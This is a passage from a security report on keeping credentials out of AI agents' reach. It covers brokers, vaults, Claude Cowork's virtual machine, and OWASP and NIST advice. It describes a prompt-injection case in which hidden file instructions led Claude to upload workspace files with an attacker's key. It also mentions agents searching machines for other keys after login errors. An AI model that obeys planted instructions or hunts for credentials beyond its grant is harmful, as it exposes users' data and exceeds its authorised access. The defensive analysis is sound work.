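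The design also splits the broker in two. One part approves or rejects requests and never handles credentials, while the other issues credentials only with a signed approval from the first. The first part must ignore the agent's stated reason for a request, though the broker keeps that reason for later investigations. Anthropic similarly hides the agent's prose from its classifier.

This split matters because a broker gathers many credentials in one place. Hartman's main example of the danger is LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' API keys and routes their requests to model providers. In March 2026, attackers put a credential-stealing program into LiteLLM's published packages. Hartman uses this attack to argue for brokers, but it also shows a risk of using them, because LiteLLM held keys for other programs, much as a broker does. Kenney and colleagues give another example from June 2024,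 when the AI platform Hugging Face found unauthorised access to the secrets its users had stored for their hosted apps and advised them to replace their credentials.

### The five-stage chain

Kenney and colleagues describe how a credential gets from a prompt to a breach in five stages:

1. **Introduction.** A secret enters through a message, a source file or a tool's settings.
2. **Propagation.** The software around the model copies it elsewhere, for example into logs and saved memory.
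3. **Trigger.** Planted instructions, a malicious tool or an ordinary model error leads to its disclosure or misuse.
4. **Execution.** Whoever uses the credential reads, changes, deletes or publishes whatever its permissions allow.
5. **Persistence.** The credential keeps working outside the session and the company's control.

In the nightly job case, the first two stages were complete before the agent explained the failure, because the password was already in the transcript and at the provider. Kenney and colleagues argue that a vault, their term for a broker with its own secret store, can eliminate these two stages, because software can't copy a secret it never receives. This is true of secrets in the vault, but not of a password that another program prints to a log.

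They don't claim that a vault fixes the fourth and fifth stages. An agent that never holds a token can still request a destructive action through the connection, and a long-lived token still works for anyone who gets it some other way.

### Sixteen probes of a vault

On 27 September 2026, the researchers tested their company's product, Corvic Security Vault, in two experiments. In each, they ran a fixed list of checks from inside the sandbox where agents' code runs, with access to one connection. The connection was to FRED, an economic data service, in the first experiment and to GitHub in the second.

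The code queried GitHub for the logged-in user and got an answer, although it contained no token and had not added one to its request. The researchers needed to show that the connection worked because a sandbox with no network access would also have leaked nothing.

They then looked for the credential in places where an agent might find it:

- None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables had a suspicious name or a value in a known key format.
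- None of 12 common locations for credential files existed.
- Three websites that send back a copy of whatever request they receive showed no token.
- OpenAI's server, which neither connection covered, reported that the request had no credentials.
- Two internal addresses from which cloud machines can often obtain credentials did not respond.

All 16 probes gave the result the researchers had specified in advance. In one, the code could open the system file of environment variables, but the file contained no recognisable secret. The same kind of file exposed a key in Microsoft's test of the Claude Code GitHub Action. A harness that keeps keys out of a process doesn't have to block every tool that could open that file.

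The FRED connection failed because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error, so the code got no data, but nothing leaked. Kenney and colleagues report this as a sign that storing credentials centrally doesn't ensure that each connection is set up correctly. They scored whether connections worked separately from whether they were secure, so this failure doesn't lower the security score of 16 out of 16.

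These results are encouraging but limited. The researchers chose the probes for their own company's product, and sixteen hand-picked checks can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The search for leaked values relied on known formats, so it could have missed a key in an unusual format, as an input filter can. The researchers also didn't test redirects, a hostile website at an approved address, or how the product stores and encrypts its secrets. Because the list of probes was fixed, the experiments don't show what a capable model would find if planted text told it to search for secrets. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established injection benchmark against such a vault.

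### Credentials outside Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs on the user's own computer. Its main protection is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files, rather than a broker for each service. On the real computer, the virtual machine can open only Claude's settings folder and a workspace folder that the user picks. According to Anthropic, the user's credentials stay in the keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords, and never enter the virtual machine. The virtual machine instead gets a token that has reduced permissions and works for one session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's own.

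This design also protects credentials that nobody has registered with a broker. For example, code in Cowork's virtual machine couldn't open the file of cloud credentials from Anthropic's phishing exercise unless the user had chosen a folder containing it. But if the employee had put the nightly job's log in the workspace, the agent could still have read the password.

Anthropic has since moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, because any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable when the loop ran inside. The code that the agent writes still runs inside. Local MCP servers run outside, like other software that a user installs. Each one can extend what the agent can reach, and Anthropic leaves a company's administrators to decide which to allow.

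### The upload through an approved domain

Cowork also had an egress control, a limit outside the model on where data could go. A proxy allowed traffic only to approved websites, which had to include Anthropic's own API because Cowork can't work without it. Someone outside the company reported that access to the API was enough to steal data.

The attack started with a file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.

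The attack used only the attacker's key, which was included in the malicious file, so keeping the user's keys in the keychain did not prevent it.

Anthropic concluded that it should treat each entry on such a list as a "capability grant", because approving a website approves everything that anyone can do there. It added a second proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to the API only if they carry that machine's own session token, so the attacker's key no longer works there. The check had to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. Anthropic notes that its own custom proxy was the part that failed, while the standard isolation software worked.

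The same problem would arise if the company in the nightly job example approved the library's whole website. If that website hosts many projects, the agent could also post to an attacker's project. A tighter rule would allow the agent only to create bug reports in the library's project. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the website, the type of request, the path, the account and the amount of data, and preventing redirects from sending a credential elsewhere.

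Even the tighter rule would allow a bug report that contains the password. Egress control limits who can receive the data, but here it permits everyone who reads the library's bug reports. To block the report, the harness would also need to examine the draft or track where its contents came from, as information-flow rules do.

In *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, Bhinder (2026) describes a broker that the company TRM Labs built for its own use, and argues that sandboxes and egress limits don't matter once an agent can read an API key. This goes too far, because an agent with no way to send data out can't leak the key. But most useful agents need some outside connection, and the upload from Cowork needed only one approved website.

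### What an agent can do without the key

A broker, like a placeholder, doesn't stop a misled agent from using a credential. If `library-bugs` also has permission to delete reports, an attacker who controls the agent's instructions can make the agent delete them without learning the token.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after introducing their vault. Each score was likelihood multiplied by harm, both rated from one to five.

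| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The agent sends a credential to the wrong website | 20 | 4 |
| Someone reuses a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| An agent follows planted instructions | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

These reductions are estimates, and the large ones come from people who sell the product, so the small ones are more convincing. A vault does almost nothing to reduce the risk from a connection with too many permissions, because the service accepts the token for every action the token permits, wherever it is stored.

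Private data that isn't a credential can leak too. The log in the nightly job example may contain customers' names, which the agent could quote in a public bug report. A reply through a broker can also include other secrets. An agent with a brokered connection to a cloud account might request a server's settings and get back a password stored there. The broker keeps its own token from the agent, but it may not examine the replies it passes on.

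### Narrow permissions and short lifetimes

Companies can reduce the remaining risk by limiting what each credential allows and how long it works, which was the usual advice before AI agents existed. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes agents' identity problems as mostly ones that security teams have faced for decades. NIST warns people against sharing their passwords with agents, and recommends giving each agent its own identity and permissions, linked to the person or system that runs it. The order database would then record a login by the agent instead of one by `report_job`, and an administrator could cancel the agent's access without stopping the job.

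Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing. The agent can investigate the missing orders through a connection that can only read the order database, so a mistake during the investigation couldn't change any orders. It would need a second connection that can write to the reporting system to copy the orders there, and the company could require approval for using it.

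Short credential lifetimes help even with copies that nobody knows about. If the nightly job had logged in with a token that lasted an hour, the token in the log would probably have expired before the employee arrived in the morning. The agent could then have quoted the line in full without giving anyone access to the database. An automated attack may need much less than an hour, though. In Adversa's test of Copilot CLI, the stolen file arrived in 28 seconds, so even the 60-second credential in Hartman's sample request could still have been valid when it reached an attacker.

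### What OWASP and NIST recommend

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a beta list for MCP. Its first entry covers hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens and secrets in model memory or logs. Another covers narrow or temporary permissions that grow over time. The last covers context shared between tasks, users or agents, which can expose private information even when nobody has stolen a key.

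In August, OWASP (2026) published the newest edition of the main list of security risks for language model applications. Prompt injection is first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Another entry, hidden context exposure, is closely related to secrets in prompts. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the software vendor Superblocks, OWASP advises assuming that all context is discoverable and "never placing secrets there".

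Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP also compared practitioners' fears with recorded incidents. The two differed for prompt injection but matched closely for sensitive information disclosure. A company that prepares only for attackers would therefore miss a well-documented part of the problem.

OWASP's separate list for agents recommends "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task", as quoted by Descope, which sells identity software. Entro Security's *Practical Takeaways from the OWASP Securing Agentic Apps Guide* reports similar advice from another OWASP document, including strictly separating read and write permissions.

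NIST supports the same principles but has not finished its guidance for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February, ask how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They also ask how to give an agent the fewest necessary permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. By November, NIST had published a summary of the replies but was still collecting comments, according to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order in September told federal agencies to write instead of "Artificial Intelligence".)

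A second NIST project will adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents, but the only outline so far concerns predictive AI. NIST's general advice on protecting tokens, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), is also a draft. Companies can follow the principles now but will have to work out many of the details themselves.

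### When to replace an exposed credential

Once a secret has entered a context window, its owner often can't find every copy. Replacing the credential and cancelling the old one makes all the copies useless, including those at the provider and in the transcript. Replacement can take a lot of work if several programs share the credential, so the response should depend on what the credential gives access to and where the copies may have gone.

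| Situation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The agent posted the secret where outsiders can read it. | Replace it at once, then remove the post. |
| A production password entered a session that also contained outsiders' text, and the agent could send data out. | Replace it promptly, even without signs of theft. |
| A production password entered a session with no outside text, and the only copies are in the transcript and at the provider. | Replace it soon, unless the company accepts those copies and can delete or protect them. |
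| A token with narrow permissions will expire within the hour. | Cancel it if that is easy, or let it expire. |
| The password opens only a test database with invented data. | Leave it, unless the same password is in use elsewhere. |

The service's records can help with the cases in the middle. Microsoft advises projects to monitor how each key is used and to set alerts for new network addresses, sudden increases in traffic and kinds of requests the workflow has never made. An unexpected login is a good reason to replace a credential immediately. The lack of one is weaker evidence that the credential is safe, because a thief may wait before using it.

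In the nightly job example, the company should also stop the job from printing the database address. Otherwise the next failed connection will put the new password in the log. If the old password is already on the library's website, the company should replace it without waiting for that fix, and may have to replace it again afterward.

Replacing keys after every read would be excessive. An agent that tests a program may open the same `.env` file every day, and a team that had to replace the keys each time would soon ignore the rule. The team would do better to fill that file with keys that work only with test services and keep the production keys somewhere else. Using one key for each environment and workflow, as Microsoft advises, also makes replacement easier, since the new key has to go to only one place.

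### The costs of separate custody

People under pressure may not set up a broker, because somebody has to register each service, choose the permissions and test the connection, while pasting a key into a prompt takes seconds. NIST acknowledges that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get it working. It says that for consumers in particular, the secure way to give an agent access also has to be the easy way, or people will keep sharing their passwords.

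Many services still use static keys. Okta's *Threat Research* found that three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for security teams, can log in with an API key. Okta sells identity software, and its figure doesn't show how many of these plugins also offer a safer method. To set up a plugin with a key, an administrator creates a long-lived token and uploads it to Microsoft, and Copilot sends it with each request. The token needn't enter the model's context, but a copy stolen from elsewhere would work until somebody cancelled it.

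For a service that accepts only static keys, Hartman recommends a proxy that holds the key and gives the agent a temporary token for the proxy itself. The proxy has to handle each service's way of logging in, which is the kind of detail that went wrong with FRED.

Isolation can also interfere with a company's other security measures. Customers asked Anthropic why their monitoring software couldn't track activity inside Cowork. The virtual machine that confines the agent also blocks that software, so administrators can retrieve records of what happened but can't watch it live.

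Debugging is harder when the agent can't read the real configuration. An agent that received FRED's error message would know that the key was missing from the request, but not why. It might then search the machine for another key, as Anthropic's agents have done after login errors. A broker could help by showing the agent the settings that aren't secret, such as the URL and whether the key goes in the URL or a header. Those settings would have been enough to find the fault with FRED.

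They won't help if the fault is in the secret itself or appears only with the production settings. If the company still wants the agent to investigate, it can copy the configuration into an isolated session with no network access beyond the model provider, then replace every credential in that configuration as soon as the work is finished.
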